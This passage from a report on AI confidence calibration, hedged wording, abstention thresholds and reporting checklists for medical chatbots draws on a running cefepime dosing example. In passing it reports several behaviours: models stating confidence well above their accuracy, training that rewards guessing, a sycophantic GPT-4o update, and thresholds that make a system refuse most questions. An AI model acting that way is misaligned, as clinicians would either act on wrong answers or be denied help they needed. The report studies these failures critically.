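| Hid the pile's difference from the figure | Recalibrated by participants' confidence | 0.12 | 0.033 |

Calibration error would have been a poor guide to alignment here, because the least aligned of the three groups with the original figure had the lowest calibration error.

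Among participants who first guessed the pile's less common colour, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the more common one at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group. When participants had already guessed the more common colour, the better-aligned groups kept it one or two points less often than the least aligned group.

The 15-point gap probably overstates the effect of alignment, because the groups saw different cards. When the cards hid how the pile differed from the figure, there were fewer chances for the figure to contradict a bad guess. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also calculated the best that participants could have done by always trusting higher figures more, and found that it barely differed between groups, so the theorem can't explain a gap that large.

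The last two rows give a cleaner comparison, since both groups saw cards chosen in the same way and only the figure differed. Recalibration improved final guesses by about two points whether the first guess was good or bad, though the evidence was strong for good first guesses and weak for bad ones. That improvement could matter over thousands of prescriptions, but it is small for a method that requires asking every user how sure they are.

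Alignment may help more over time by making a good rule easier to learn. In the card game, the researchers sorted participants' confidence into four levels, and the original figure took up to 13 values, giving up to 52 combinations. Without alignment, a user might have to learn what to do in each combination, whereas perfect alignment reduces this to four cut-offs, one per confidence level. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez tested this on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026). Algorithms that looked for cut-offs learned faster on every task except the income one. But the learners were algorithms rather than people, and they were given the right answer after every decision, which doctors often aren't.

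The theory applies to any adviser that gives a figure, including a language model, but it covers only decisions between two options, such as accepting or rejecting an answer. A doctor has other options, such as changing the dose or calling a pharmacist.

### Measuring users' confidence

A chatbot that calibrates its figures to the user's confidence has to ask for that confidence before showing an answer's figure. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) note in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that people are typically poor at giving calibrated confidence. That alone does no harm, because the correction groups the answers for which users said they were "sure" and measures how often those answers are right.

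Inconsistency is more damaging. If a doctor would be sure of an answer one day and doubtful about the same answer another day, the groups mean less and the correction loses its value. The card game couldn't measure this, because each participant played only 24 rounds and never saw the same type of pile twice. The correction also came from other people's data. A hospital that did the same would give a cautious doctor figures fitted to colleagues who say "sure" more readily.

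### How AI confidence changes people's own confidence

Calibrating figures to users' confidence also assumes that seeing the figures doesn't change that confidence. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *As Confidence Aligns*. They asked 270 people to predict from personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI system, then 40 more alone. The system, a conventional classifier rather than a language model, was right on 80% of its questions and showed an average confidence of 80.4%.

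Participants' average confidence moved about 0.4 standard deviations closer to the system's in the second stage. In the third stage, when the system was gone, it was still about 0.3 closer than in the first. Their accuracy did not change. Most were already overconfident, and the system was more confident still, so moving towards its figure made their calibration worse. More accurate participants were slightly more confident in the first stage, but there was no detectable link between accuracy and confidence in the later stages.

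The shift occurred even though participants in the second stage always rated their confidence in their own prediction before seeing the figure. If the figures caused it, they must have been the ones participants had seen on earlier questions. Immediate feedback on whether each prediction was right reduced the shift.

No group in the experiment worked without the system throughout, so practice could have caused some of the shift by making people more confident. Li and colleagues argue against this by pointing out that some participants whose confidence started above the system's became less confident. But people with unusually high first ratings tend to give lower ones later anyway.

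A later experiment gives better evidence that the figures themselves change people's confidence, because it randomly varied which figures people saw. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous. They practised with an image classifier that was right 94% of the time, then worked without it. One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy, another saw recalibrated probabilities, and a third saw only its verdicts.

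Only the cautious figures improved people's own calibration, reducing their calibration error by 0.046. Participants who had seen them gave fewer extreme probabilities afterwards. The figures that described the classifier best produced no detectable improvement in calibration. Accuracy rose by about three or four points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them.

However, understating a system's confidence makes it less helpful while it is in use. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that underconfident figures led people to disregard useful advice, so it improved their accuracy less. A hospital might choose understated figures for training students but would want accurate ones for treating patients.

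The evidence from language models is less direct. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) randomly assigned 300 people to plan events with or without advice from GPT-4. The advice included no confidence figure, but receiving it made people more confident in both themselves and the system. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, showing uncertainty figures lowered people's confidence in their own answers. Neither study tested whether the change lasts when people later work alone.

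If it does persist, a correction fitted to users' confidence will go out of date as they use the system. In the example, 40 of the answers marked 80% seemed doubtful to the clinician. Suppose that, after months of seeing high marks, the clinician becomes sure of 20 of those 40, and that 10 of the 20 are right. The clinician is now sure of 80 answers with that mark, of which 70 are right. The correction would still mark all 80 as 100%, although 10 are wrong.

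## Rules that match a model's wording, abstention and referral to its confidence

Fitting confidence figures to each user is demanding. It is simpler to let the model's own figure determine what the doctor sees. If the figure for the cefepime dose is low, the chatbot could word the recommendation cautiously, or withhold it and refer the doctor to a pharmacist.

### Whether wording follows measured confidence

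A wording rule requires phrases such as "I'm sure" and "I'm not sure" to match a measured level of confidence. Language models don't reliably do this by themselves. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, most with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions and rated its confidence in its answers from 0 to 10. The researchers compared these ratings with how the model divided its token probability among the options.

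For single answers, the correlation between a model's token probabilities and its stated confidence averaged only 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. The correlation was 0.483 when the researchers compared averages over whole sets of answers, because models with higher average token probabilities also tended to state higher confidence. But a doctor needs to judge a single answer, and among models trained to follow instructions, even the correlation between averages was close to zero.

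Token probability is an imperfect guide, so a mismatch between it and stated confidence doesn't show which is wrong. But stated confidence also matched the share of right answers poorly, with an average calibration error of 0.287 for instruction-trained models and 0.191 for raw ones. Many models scored almost every answer near the top of the scale, so their scores did little to distinguish doubtful answers from safe ones.

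Criticism, praise and irrelevant remarks (such as "Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy") also raised the models' stated confidence and weakened its link with token probability. Telling the models to base their confidence on their internal probabilities made no significant difference. These are small models, and larger ones may do better, but a developer can't assume that an instruction to "express uncertainty when unsure" will produce hedges in the right places.

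Choosing the phrase outside the model is more dependable. The developer measures confidence with the procedure that works best on graded answers, corrects the figure, looks up the matching phrase in a table and inserts it. Steyvers and colleagues matched three phrases to token probability in this way, and the phrases helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

A choice of three confidence phrases carries less information than a numerical score. In a small test, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano answer each question 16 times and chose the final answer by vote. Accuracy was 73.1% with equal votes, 75.3% when they weighted each vote by the model's choice of "very confident", "moderately confident" or "uncertain", and 78.3% when they weighted it by the model's confidence score from 0 to 10.

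### What people do when a chatbot is "not sure"

Hedges can reduce over-reliance even when they are unrelated to which answers are wrong. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, had 404 people answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with web access. Most participants also saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had given in July 2023, half of them wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. In two other groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

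First-person hedges lowered participants' agreement with the system from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised their accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. With impersonal hedges, agreement was 77.6% and accuracy was 67.9%, and neither differed significantly from the results without hedges. Participants who saw no AI answers were the most accurate, at 74.2%, though they might not have been if the system had made fewer errors.

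The table gives the share of participants who answered correctly, depending on whether the system was right and whether its answer had a hedge.

| Group | System right, no hedge | System right, hedge | System wrong, no hedge | System wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 77.9% | | 64.7% | |
| AI answers, never hedged | 88.5% | | 33.0% | |
| First-person hedges on half | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
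| Impersonal hedges on half | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

These numbers complicate the idea that first-person wording works better. Within each group, the impersonal hedge raised the share of people who rejected a wrong answer by 15 percentage points, compared with 8 for the first-person hedge, but it also made more people reject right answers. The first-person group did better overall partly because it was more careful with wrong answers that had no hedge (43.6% correct, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge). Seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers may have made people doubt the system as a whole. The breakdown is exploratory, and the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly in overall agreement or accuracy.

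A perfect wording rule would hedge every wrong answer and no right one. The last column suggests that with such a rule, participants would still have accepted about half of the wrong answers if they had reacted to hedges as they did here. Readers might do better if they learned that the hedges were dependable, but these participants couldn't learn that because the hedges they saw were random.

People who saw a hedged wrong answer did worse than people who saw no AI answer. On the questions the system got wrong, 64.7% of people without AI answers were correct, compared with 52.0% and 48.0% in the two groups that saw hedged answers. This supports withholding an answer that is probably wrong, at least when the user can look for a better one.

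### Why one phrase means different probabilities to different readers

Suppose a chatbot says "I'm fairly sure" when its answer is 70% to 85% likely to be right, and two doctors would each act on a dose only if it were at least 80% likely to be right. One doctor takes the phrase to mean about 65% and calls a pharmacist every time. The other takes it to mean about 90% and acts on every such answer, including those with a 70% chance of being right. The first doctor relies on the answers too little and the second too much, even though the wording matches the measured confidence exactly.

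"Fairly sure" covers a range of confidence levels, and each reader has to choose a point in it. Readers may base that choice on how they use the phrase themselves, how often they expect a chatbot to be right about doses, or how much harm a mistake would do. The phrase also sounds weaker from a chatbot that usually writes "certain" than from one that usually writes "not sure".

Readers may also disagree about whether a hedge indicates how likely an answer is to be correct. When Kim and colleagues asked participants why the system had expressed uncertainty, 102 of 186 thought it had been unable to answer the question properly, for instance because its sources conflicted. A few gave reasons unrelated to the answer's accuracy, such as avoiding blame or trying "to appear more human". Someone who thinks a hedge is only there to avoid blame has no reason to check a hedged answer more carefully than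 any other. All the participants were in the United States and read English, and speakers of other languages may interpret the same phrase differently in translation.

Printing the range beside the phrase, as in "fairly sure (70% to 85%)", would make the phrase less ambiguous. But some readers would misinterpret the percentages, as some of Warren and colleagues' interviewees did.

### A threshold set by the stakes

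A stricter rule withholds an answer unless it is likely enough to be right, given what a mistake would cost. Let $B$ be the benefit of acting on a right answer, $L$ the loss from acting on a wrong one, and $p$ the probability that the answer is right. If referral to a qualified person counts as zero, answering is better on average when

$$pB - (1-p)L > 0$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{L}{L+B}$$

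If a wrong cefepime dose does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, then $L = 9$, $B = 1$ and the threshold is 0.9. For a question about what cefepime treats, a wrong answer might do only as much harm as a right one does good, and the threshold would be 0.5. A model whose confidence is between 0.5 and 0.9 on both questions should therefore refer the dosing question and answer the other.

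The rule depends heavily on calibration. If a model states 95% confidence but is right only 80% of the time, its answers pass the 0.9 threshold. Users who act on them would lose an average of 1 point per answer (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9), whereas referring every question would lose none. If the developer first corrected the 95% to 80%, the rule would refer all of these questions.

A good average isn't enough either. Suppose a hospital tests 100 answers and finds 90 right, which just meets its threshold for acting on them. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses nine, acting on all 100 gains nothing overall. But if half of the answers have an accurate confidence figure of 98% and the other half 82%, acting only on the first half gains 40 points, since 49 of those answers are right and one is wrong.

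Referral is rarely worth exactly zero. If its value is $V$, the threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{L+V}{L+B}$$

| What referral leads to | Value of referral | Threshold with $L = 9$, $B = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist who usually finds the right dose quickly | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| No gain or loss | 0 | 0.90 |
| A long delay for a patient with a serious infection | −2 | 0.70 |

A chatbot in a hospital with a pharmacist on call should therefore refer more questions than one used where nobody else is available, even if the drug and the model are the same. A developer who sets a single threshold for every user can't account for this, but the hospital can if it puts numbers on harms that are hard to compare.

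### The cost of too many refusals

A high threshold can make a system refer almost every question. In the opening example of 100 answers, 80 had an 85% chance of being right after recalibration and 20 had a 50% chance. With a threshold of 90%, the system would refer all 100 questions, including the 78 it would have answered correctly.

Referring all 100 questions is the right policy if referral loses no points, because acting on all 100 answers would lose 120. But suppose each referral loses one point through delay and staff time. Referring everything then loses 100 points, while answering the 80 safer questions and referring the other 20 loses only 60. A developer who ignores the losses from referral will set the threshold too high and make users worse off while reporting fewer errors.

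Better discrimination reduces refusals. If the same model could tell more of its right answers from its wrong ones, its confidence in some right answers would rise above 90% and the system could give them. Without that improvement, a strict limit on errors can mean withholding about half of the right answers, as in the simulation by Yona and colleagues.

A threshold would also block answers mostly for the patients whose doses are hardest to work out, such as those with failing kidneys and many medicines. Their doctors might need the most help. Some users would rephrase the question until they got an answer, or switch to a chatbot with a lower threshold.

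Frequent expressions of doubt can make people less willing to use a system, even if it never refuses to answer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants' willingness to use the system was 2.91 out of 5 when half of its answers had first-person hedges and 3.25 when none did. Lower willingness is appropriate for a system that is wrong half the time, but developers who want to keep their users have a reason to prevent it.

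A system can often avoid a full refusal by giving a less specific answer. For example, a model may have only a 60% chance of naming the right cefepime dose but a 99% chance of being right that the patient needs less than the standard dose. The system could say that the patient needs a reduced dose and refer the doctor to a pharmacist for the amount. This would warn against the most dangerous mistake without recommending a doubtful number.

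### Whether models follow a threshold they are told

A developer can state the threshold in the prompt and let the model decide when to answer, instead of calculating a confidence figure separately. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. The prompt offered full credit for a right answer, none for a wrong one and partial credit for abstaining. If abstaining earns 90% credit, for example, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. This is equivalent to gaining one point for a right answer, losing nine for a wrong one and scoring zero for abstaining.

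The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four would have scored higher by never answering, so fewer than 90% of the answers they gave at the 0.9 threshold must have been right. SimpleQA's questions are unusually hard, and the models date from 2025, so newer models might do better on questions about common drugs. Still, a hospital that simply wrote "answer only if you are at least 90% sure" into its instructions would be relying on an ability these models lacked.

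Kalai and colleagues also tested a basic safeguard. The model answered twice, compared the two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. This cut errors for all four models but also lowered the number of right answers, so the safeguard looked harmful if only right answers counted. When the prompt stated how abstentions and errors would be scored, the safeguard improved every model's results at every threshold. When the prompt gave no credit for abstaining, the model chose the better of its two answers instead. Like sampling agreement, the safeguard can't catch an error that the model repeats.

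### Developers' written rules

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) listed "expressing uncertainty" among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). In October 2026, it announced the current version, which has five core values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as "being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about".

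Kalai and colleagues, three of whom were at OpenAI when they began the work, describe the company's earlier guidance as a vague ranking in which a correct answer is better than no answer, which is better than a wrong one. This ranking doesn't settle how confident a model should be before it answers. It holds for any positive benefit from a correct answer and any positive loss from a wrong one, so it is compatible with a confidence threshold of either 1% or 99%.

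The current Spec also gives a reason not to withhold doubtful answers. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns against a model deciding for itself what a user "really" wants. If the user might regret a choice, such as sending an angry email, the model can raise the relevant considerations but should leave the decision to the user. For the cefepime question, this would favour stating the dose with a clear warning over withholding it. The results from Kim and colleagues suggest that many readers would accept the dose despite the warning.

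The two approaches are compatible if the organisation using the model chooses the threshold. Under the Spec, businesses that build on OpenAI's models can direct their applications within OpenAI's boundaries. A hospital could therefore require referral when the model's confidence in a drug dose is below 90%, and a revision app for medical students could show every answer with a hedge. Models don't follow such thresholds reliably, so the hospital would do better to enforce its rule with separate software.

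Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets out how the company wants its models to think and behave. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's document. Guidance about character may help in cases the rules don't cover. A rule is easier to check against individual answers, but only if it specifies how likely an answer must be to be correct before the model may give it without a warning.

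A model may not follow the rules its developer publishes. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025), which examines whether models comply with their developers' specifications, cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although the Spec discouraged flattery. OpenAI traced the problem partly to an added training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

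Testing a rule about uncertainty requires graded questions, a stated threshold, and a count of how often the model answered when it should have abstained or abstained when it should have answered. Checking whether the model ever writes "I'm not sure" is not enough. The experiment by Kalai and colleagues comes close to such a test for abstention. For wording, Zhang and colleagues recommend using graded examples to check whether stated confidence varies enough to be useful and is higher for right answers. If a model's scores cluster near 9 and 10, they advise against using them for fine distinctions. If its stated confidence is far above its token probability, they suggest flagging the answer, withholding it or sampling more answers.

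### How training rewards guessing

A model's tendency to answer too often begins before it becomes a chatbot, in the first stage of training, when it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this training produces some false statements even if every statement in the collection is true. Unlike spelling, birthdays don't follow patterns that a model can learn. A model that has learned what sentences about birthdays look like will complete a new one with a plausible date, which is usually wrong.

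Their 2026 article gives a rough lower limit for these errors. In a simplified setting, the share of false answers is at least about equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, a model that has just finished this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get country capitals wrong because they appear many times. By the same reasoning, a model should do better on a common drug's standard dose than on an unusual dose adjustment described in a single case report.

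The proof assumes that the model's probabilities match how often different texts occur, which is a different kind of calibration from having accurate confidence figures. A model could match its training text in this way and still invent a birthday. If it always replied "I don't know", it would invent nothing but would match the text badly. Later training can therefore reduce false answers by moving the model away from the patterns of its original text, and the proof does not rule out a model that states its confidence accurately.

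Later training often rewards guessing instead. Most popular tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. This makes $L = 0$ in the threshold formula, so the threshold is zero and answering with even a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. A developer who picks model versions by these scores will tend to keep the one that guesses more. That version will then answer a doctor's questions even when it falls short of the 90% confidence the doctor needs.

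Of two OpenAI models tested on SimpleQA, o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy because a few of its extra guesses were right. GPT-5-mini did better when Kalai and colleagues used prompts that stated a penalty for errors.

According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers during training often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, and a model trained on their preferences learns to sound confident whether or not it is right. This may help explain why instruction-trained models had a higher calibration error than raw ones in the study by Zhang and colleagues, though that study didn't identify which part of the training was responsible.

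Kalai and colleagues propose adding stated penalties for false answers to existing tests, because developers competing on accuracy can ignore a separate test of false answers. Their experiment supports part of this argument, since a useful safeguard looked bad under ordinary scoring but good under stated penalties. But they didn't train the models further, so the experiment doesn't show that training with stated penalties would teach a model when to abstain on medical questions.

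### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can also reward the confidence figure directly. Suppose a model gives an answer with stated confidence $c$, and $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. One possible reward is

$$R = y - (c-y)^2$$

The first term rewards a right answer, and the second subtracts the squared error from the Brier score. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

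$$p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The reward is highest when $c = p$, which means the model states its true chance of being right. Both terms are necessary because, with the squared error alone, a model could earn a perfect score by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Its stated confidence would make no difference if the reward depended only on correctness.

However, the penalty for overconfidence is small. A model that is right 80% of the time earns 0.64 on average if it states 80% and 0.6175 if it states 95%. This difference of 0.0225 per answer might have little influence on training if raters reward a confident tone even slightly more. Yet in the earlier example with a threshold of 0.9, the same overconfidence lost users a full point per answer. A developer could give the second term more weight, but too much weight would again favour wrong answers with 0% confidence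 over uncertain attempts at right ones.

Rewards also can't be more accurate than the grading. If an automatic grader rejects a correct dose because the model wrote "every 24 hours" instead of "once daily", the model will learn to state too little confidence in that answer. If the grader accepts a dose that is standard for healthy kidneys when the patient's kidneys have failed, the model will learn to recommend that dose confidently to such patients.

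## Reporting checklists: what should accompany a reliability figure

Thresholds, hedges and rewards depend on test results, so anyone who relies on them needs to know how the developer ran the tests. Developers often summarize the results as a single number. A reporting checklist lists the facts that should accompany that number, such as which questions the developer asked and how it decided which answers were right.

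### What "92% accurate" can hide

Suppose a hospital is considering a drug-information assistant that its developer advertises as "92% accurate". A completed checklist for it might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Version 4.2, connected to the hospital's drug reference |
| Prompt | A fixed form giving the patient's age, weight and kidney function |
| Question set | 500 questions: 300 on drug facts, 150 on standard doses, 50 on doses adjusted for kidney function |
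| Population | Adults with normal or moderately reduced kidney function; no children, and no patients whose kidneys had stopped working |
| Rule for marking answers | Right if every fact, amount and interval matches the drug reference; two pharmacists marked each answer |
| Result | 460 right: 291 on drug facts (97%), 141 on standard doses (94%), 28 on adjusted doses (56%) |
| Errors by severity | 6 of the 40 wrong answers could have caused serious harm, including 5 on adjusted doses |
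| Calibration data | 1,000 other questions, none on adjusted doses. In the test, 380 of the 400 answers marked 90% or higher were right, but only 12 of the 20 on adjusted doses |
| Date of test | 7 to 11 September 2026 |
| When the figure lapses | After six months, or when the model, prompt or drug reference changes |

The assistant correctly answered 56% of the test questions most similar to this case, but a doctor who knew only the headline figure might think its cefepime dose had a 92% chance of being right. With only 50 such questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 69%, and none of them involved a patient whose kidneys had stopped producing urine, as this patient's have. A "90% confident" mark beside the dose shouldn't reassure the doctor much either, since only 12 of the 20 adjusted doses marked that way were right.

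The errors also look different. Potentially serious ones made up 1.2% of all answers but 10% of the answers on adjusted doses.

The headline figure also depends on the mix of questions. If 10% of the questions on a kidney ward were about drug facts, 20% about standard doses and 70% about adjusted doses, the same assistant would answer about 68% of them correctly.

The version and date matter because a developer can replace the model behind a product without renaming it. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, a study of answers to parents' questions about vitamin D, notes that the same chatbot name may refer to different models over time. The prompt matters too, because a doctor who types a question freely and forgets to mention the patient's kidney function is not using the system that the developer tested.

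### How testing choices change the result

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) recommend reporting seven things, each because of something that changed their own results. They tested small open models, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five sets of English classification and multiple-choice questions, using five versions of the prompt for each.

They recommend printing the full prompt, including where the instruction appears. Llama-3.2-3B sorted news stories by topic with 74.7% accuracy when the instruction was next to the question, but with 27.6% accuracy when the prompt gave the instruction first, then the story, and then asked for the answer. This change lowered the accuracy of all five main models on both sets of single-sentence tasks, by 6 to 47 percentage points. It made little difference on the longer reasoning questions, which are more like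 a question about a dose.

Developers should also report the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy across prompts, because a model's size predicts this gap poorly. On film reviews, the gap was 8.4 points for Phi-4-mini and 50 points for Mistral-7B, which has almost twice as many parameters.

Two of the recommendations are to publish the exact rule for marking answers and to keep the model's full replies. When a prompt asked the models to reason step by step, their measured accuracy on science questions fell from 71–90% to 10–20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Most of the fall came from the marking program, which checked for the answer letter only at the start of the reply or the start of its last line. Karmakar and Chatterjee had kept the replies, so they could mark them again. A program that searched for phrases such as "the correct answer is" recovered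 about 94% of the lost accuracy.

The other three recommendations concern confidence. Developers should state how they turned token probabilities into a confidence figure. Suppose a model's first token has a 30% chance of being the letter B, a 10% chance of being another answer letter, and a 60% chance of being a word such as "The". Its confidence in B is 30% if the developer uses the raw probability, but 75% if only the answer letters count. Switching between these methods changed the calibration error by 0.149 on average, or by 0.114 when the researchers used one consistent definition of the model's answer.

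Developers should report how often their software could read the model's stated confidence, separately for each prompt and question set. With one prompt, Mistral-7B gave a readable figure for only 0.2% of the film reviews. An average over all prompts would have hidden this, and a calibration error calculated from the readable replies would have left out nearly all the reviews. The researchers also want developers to report whether confidence was too high or too low, because calibration error doesn't show this.

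Finally, developers should ask a model for its confidence in at least two ways, such as a percentage and a decimal. On the hardest questions, the five main models' stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal changed the size of this gap but didn't remove it.

Larger models may be less sensitive to these choices, and none of the tests involved open-ended answers such as dosing advice. The seven recommendations also omit the patients, the severity of errors and the date, so a developer could follow them all without disclosing that its tests included no patients with kidney failure.

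When people mark the answers, readers also need to know how often the markers agreed, compared with chance. Two pharmacists who each mark 92% of the answers as correct, but choose which ones at random, will agree on about 85% of the answers by chance. In this case, a reported agreement rate of 90% is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) found that 26 of 55 papers on testing AI agents reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. The papers weren't a random sample, so the share across all such papers could differ. Caban proposes minimum scores that depend on the consequences, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The minimum is 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety and 0.80 for results that decide whether an organisation may use a system.

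### Which claims a ratio supports

A number that appears to measure an AI system may measure something else. In *Four Ledgers, Not One Score*, Chang and Zhu (2026) audited a private system for testing whether AI can find errors in Japanese care notes. Software had planted 69 errors in 47 artificial notes, and reviewers had finished checking 22 of the notes. The reviewers confirmed 22 planted errors, rejected 9 and added 79 more.

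The system stored the planted errors under the name "judgeCards", as if an AI judge had found them. An ordinary scoring program would therefore report that 71% of the errors the judge flagged were real (its precision) and that it flagged 22% of the real errors (its recall). But the records contained no judge output for these notes, so the scores would have been the same however good or bad the judge was.

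| Ratio | What it measures | What it doesn't measure |
|---|---|---|
| 22 of 31 | Share of reviewed planted errors that reviewers confirmed | The judge's precision |
| 22 of 101 | Share of planted errors among all those confirmed or added | The judge's recall |
| 79 of 101 | Share of errors that reviewers added | How many errors the judge misses |
| 22 of 47 | Share of notes that reviewers finished | Accuracy over all the notes |
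| 3 of 22 | Share of finished notes that two people reviewed | How well reviewers agree |

Chang and Zhu would report a judge's precision or recall only if six conditions hold:

- The records contain the output of a fixed version of the judge.
- The judge couldn't see which errors were planted.
- Reviewers ruled on every error that it flagged.
- They searched for missed errors by a documented method.
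- The test notes were fixed in advance and separate from those used to adjust the prompt.
- A documented rule determined when two descriptions referred to the same error.

If a condition fails, the score is unknown. The audited program gave a perfect score of 1.0 whenever the denominator was zero. It also recorded every error that reviewers added as highly severe, because the form had no field for severity. The audit covers only one system, so it can't show how common such mistakes are.

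"92% accurate" can mislead users if the developer doesn't say whether the figure includes questions the assistant declined. Suppose an assistant declines 100 of 500 questions and answers 368 of the remaining 400 correctly. It is right on 92% of the questions it answers, but only about 74% of the questions people ask.

Chang and Zhu also want researchers to state, alongside each score, a claim that the score does not support. For example, *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots*, which tested five chatbots on 61 questions about bacterial vaginosis, says that its results describe answers collected over five days and don't establish a stable ranking of the chatbots or how safe they are in real use.

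### One score or several

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, propose replacing a single score with a profile of eight measures. Besides calibration, the profile covers:

- whether a system can separate what its sources say from what it has added
- whether it gives in to a user who insists on something false
- whether it keeps track of facts and its own limits during a conversation
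- whether its emotional tone is appropriate and not misleading
- whether it uses tools correctly and reports their results accurately
- whether its behaviour changes after updates
- whether statistical patterns in its text suggest fabrication

Each profile would apply to one version of a system in one field and include confidence intervals.

Averaging such measures can favour a dangerous system. A drug assistant that scores 95 out of 100 on seven measures but 20 on handling sources averages almost 86, which is higher than one that scores 85 on all eight. A hospital might still reasonably reject the first assistant because it invents references.

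The hospital still has to make one decision about each system. It can set a minimum for every measure that matters to its use, so that a good score on tone can't make up for invented references. Under the proposal, the hospital can approve, supervise, restrict or decline a system.

These eight measures are a proposal, and researchers would have to show that each test gives stable results and measures what it is meant to. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin warn that models could learn the answers to a fixed checklist, and that a profile without confidence intervals would become another leaderboard.

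### What the medical guidelines cover

Medical researchers already have two detailed checklists for language models. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) extends an older guideline for medical prediction models. *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) presents CHART, which 531 people helped develop through two rounds of voting.

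| | TRIPOD-LLM | CHART |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Authors of healthcare studies that develop, adjust or evaluate a language model | Authors of studies that ask chatbots for health advice or medical evidence and assess the answers |
| Length | 19 items with 50 sub-items, some only for certain studies | 12 items with 39 sub-items |
| Model | Name, version and last date of training | Name, version and date of release or last update |
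| Prompts | How the authors designed and chose them | The prompts themselves, their sources and how they developed |
| Date of test | For closed models, in evaluation studies | Day, month and year, with city and country |
| Marking | Measures used, assessors' qualifications and agreement | Reference standard, number of assessors, and whether they knew which chatbot they were assessing |
| Errors | Presence and type, for tasks such as answering questions at length | How wrong answers differed from the standard, and any harmful, biased or misleading answers |
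| Calibration | No item | No item |
| Human oversight | Intended level, in evaluation studies | No item |

Authors can therefore complete either checklist without comparing a model's confidence with its accuracy. The closest item in TRIPOD-LLM concerns how authors determined probabilities and thresholds, but it applies only to classification and forecasting, so a study of written answers about drug doses could skip it. The oversight item requires authors to state how much human oversight they intend, but not to test whether the people overseeing the model catch mistakes.

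Both are guidelines for reporting, not tools for judging quality. A study that used a test of ten easy questions could meet them by describing the test honestly, though the description would let readers see that the test was weak.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, will require providers of "high-risk" AI systems to state in their instructions for use what level of accuracy to expect and which metrics were used to measure it (Articles 13 and 15). Under Article 13, the instructions must also cover the system's purpose, known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect its accuracy, the arrangements for human oversight and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people.

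If the imaginary assistant were a high-risk system, its provider couldn't meet these duties by printing only "92% accurate", because the provider knows that reduced kidney function lowers the assistant's accuracy. But the articles set no minimum percentage and don't mention calibration.

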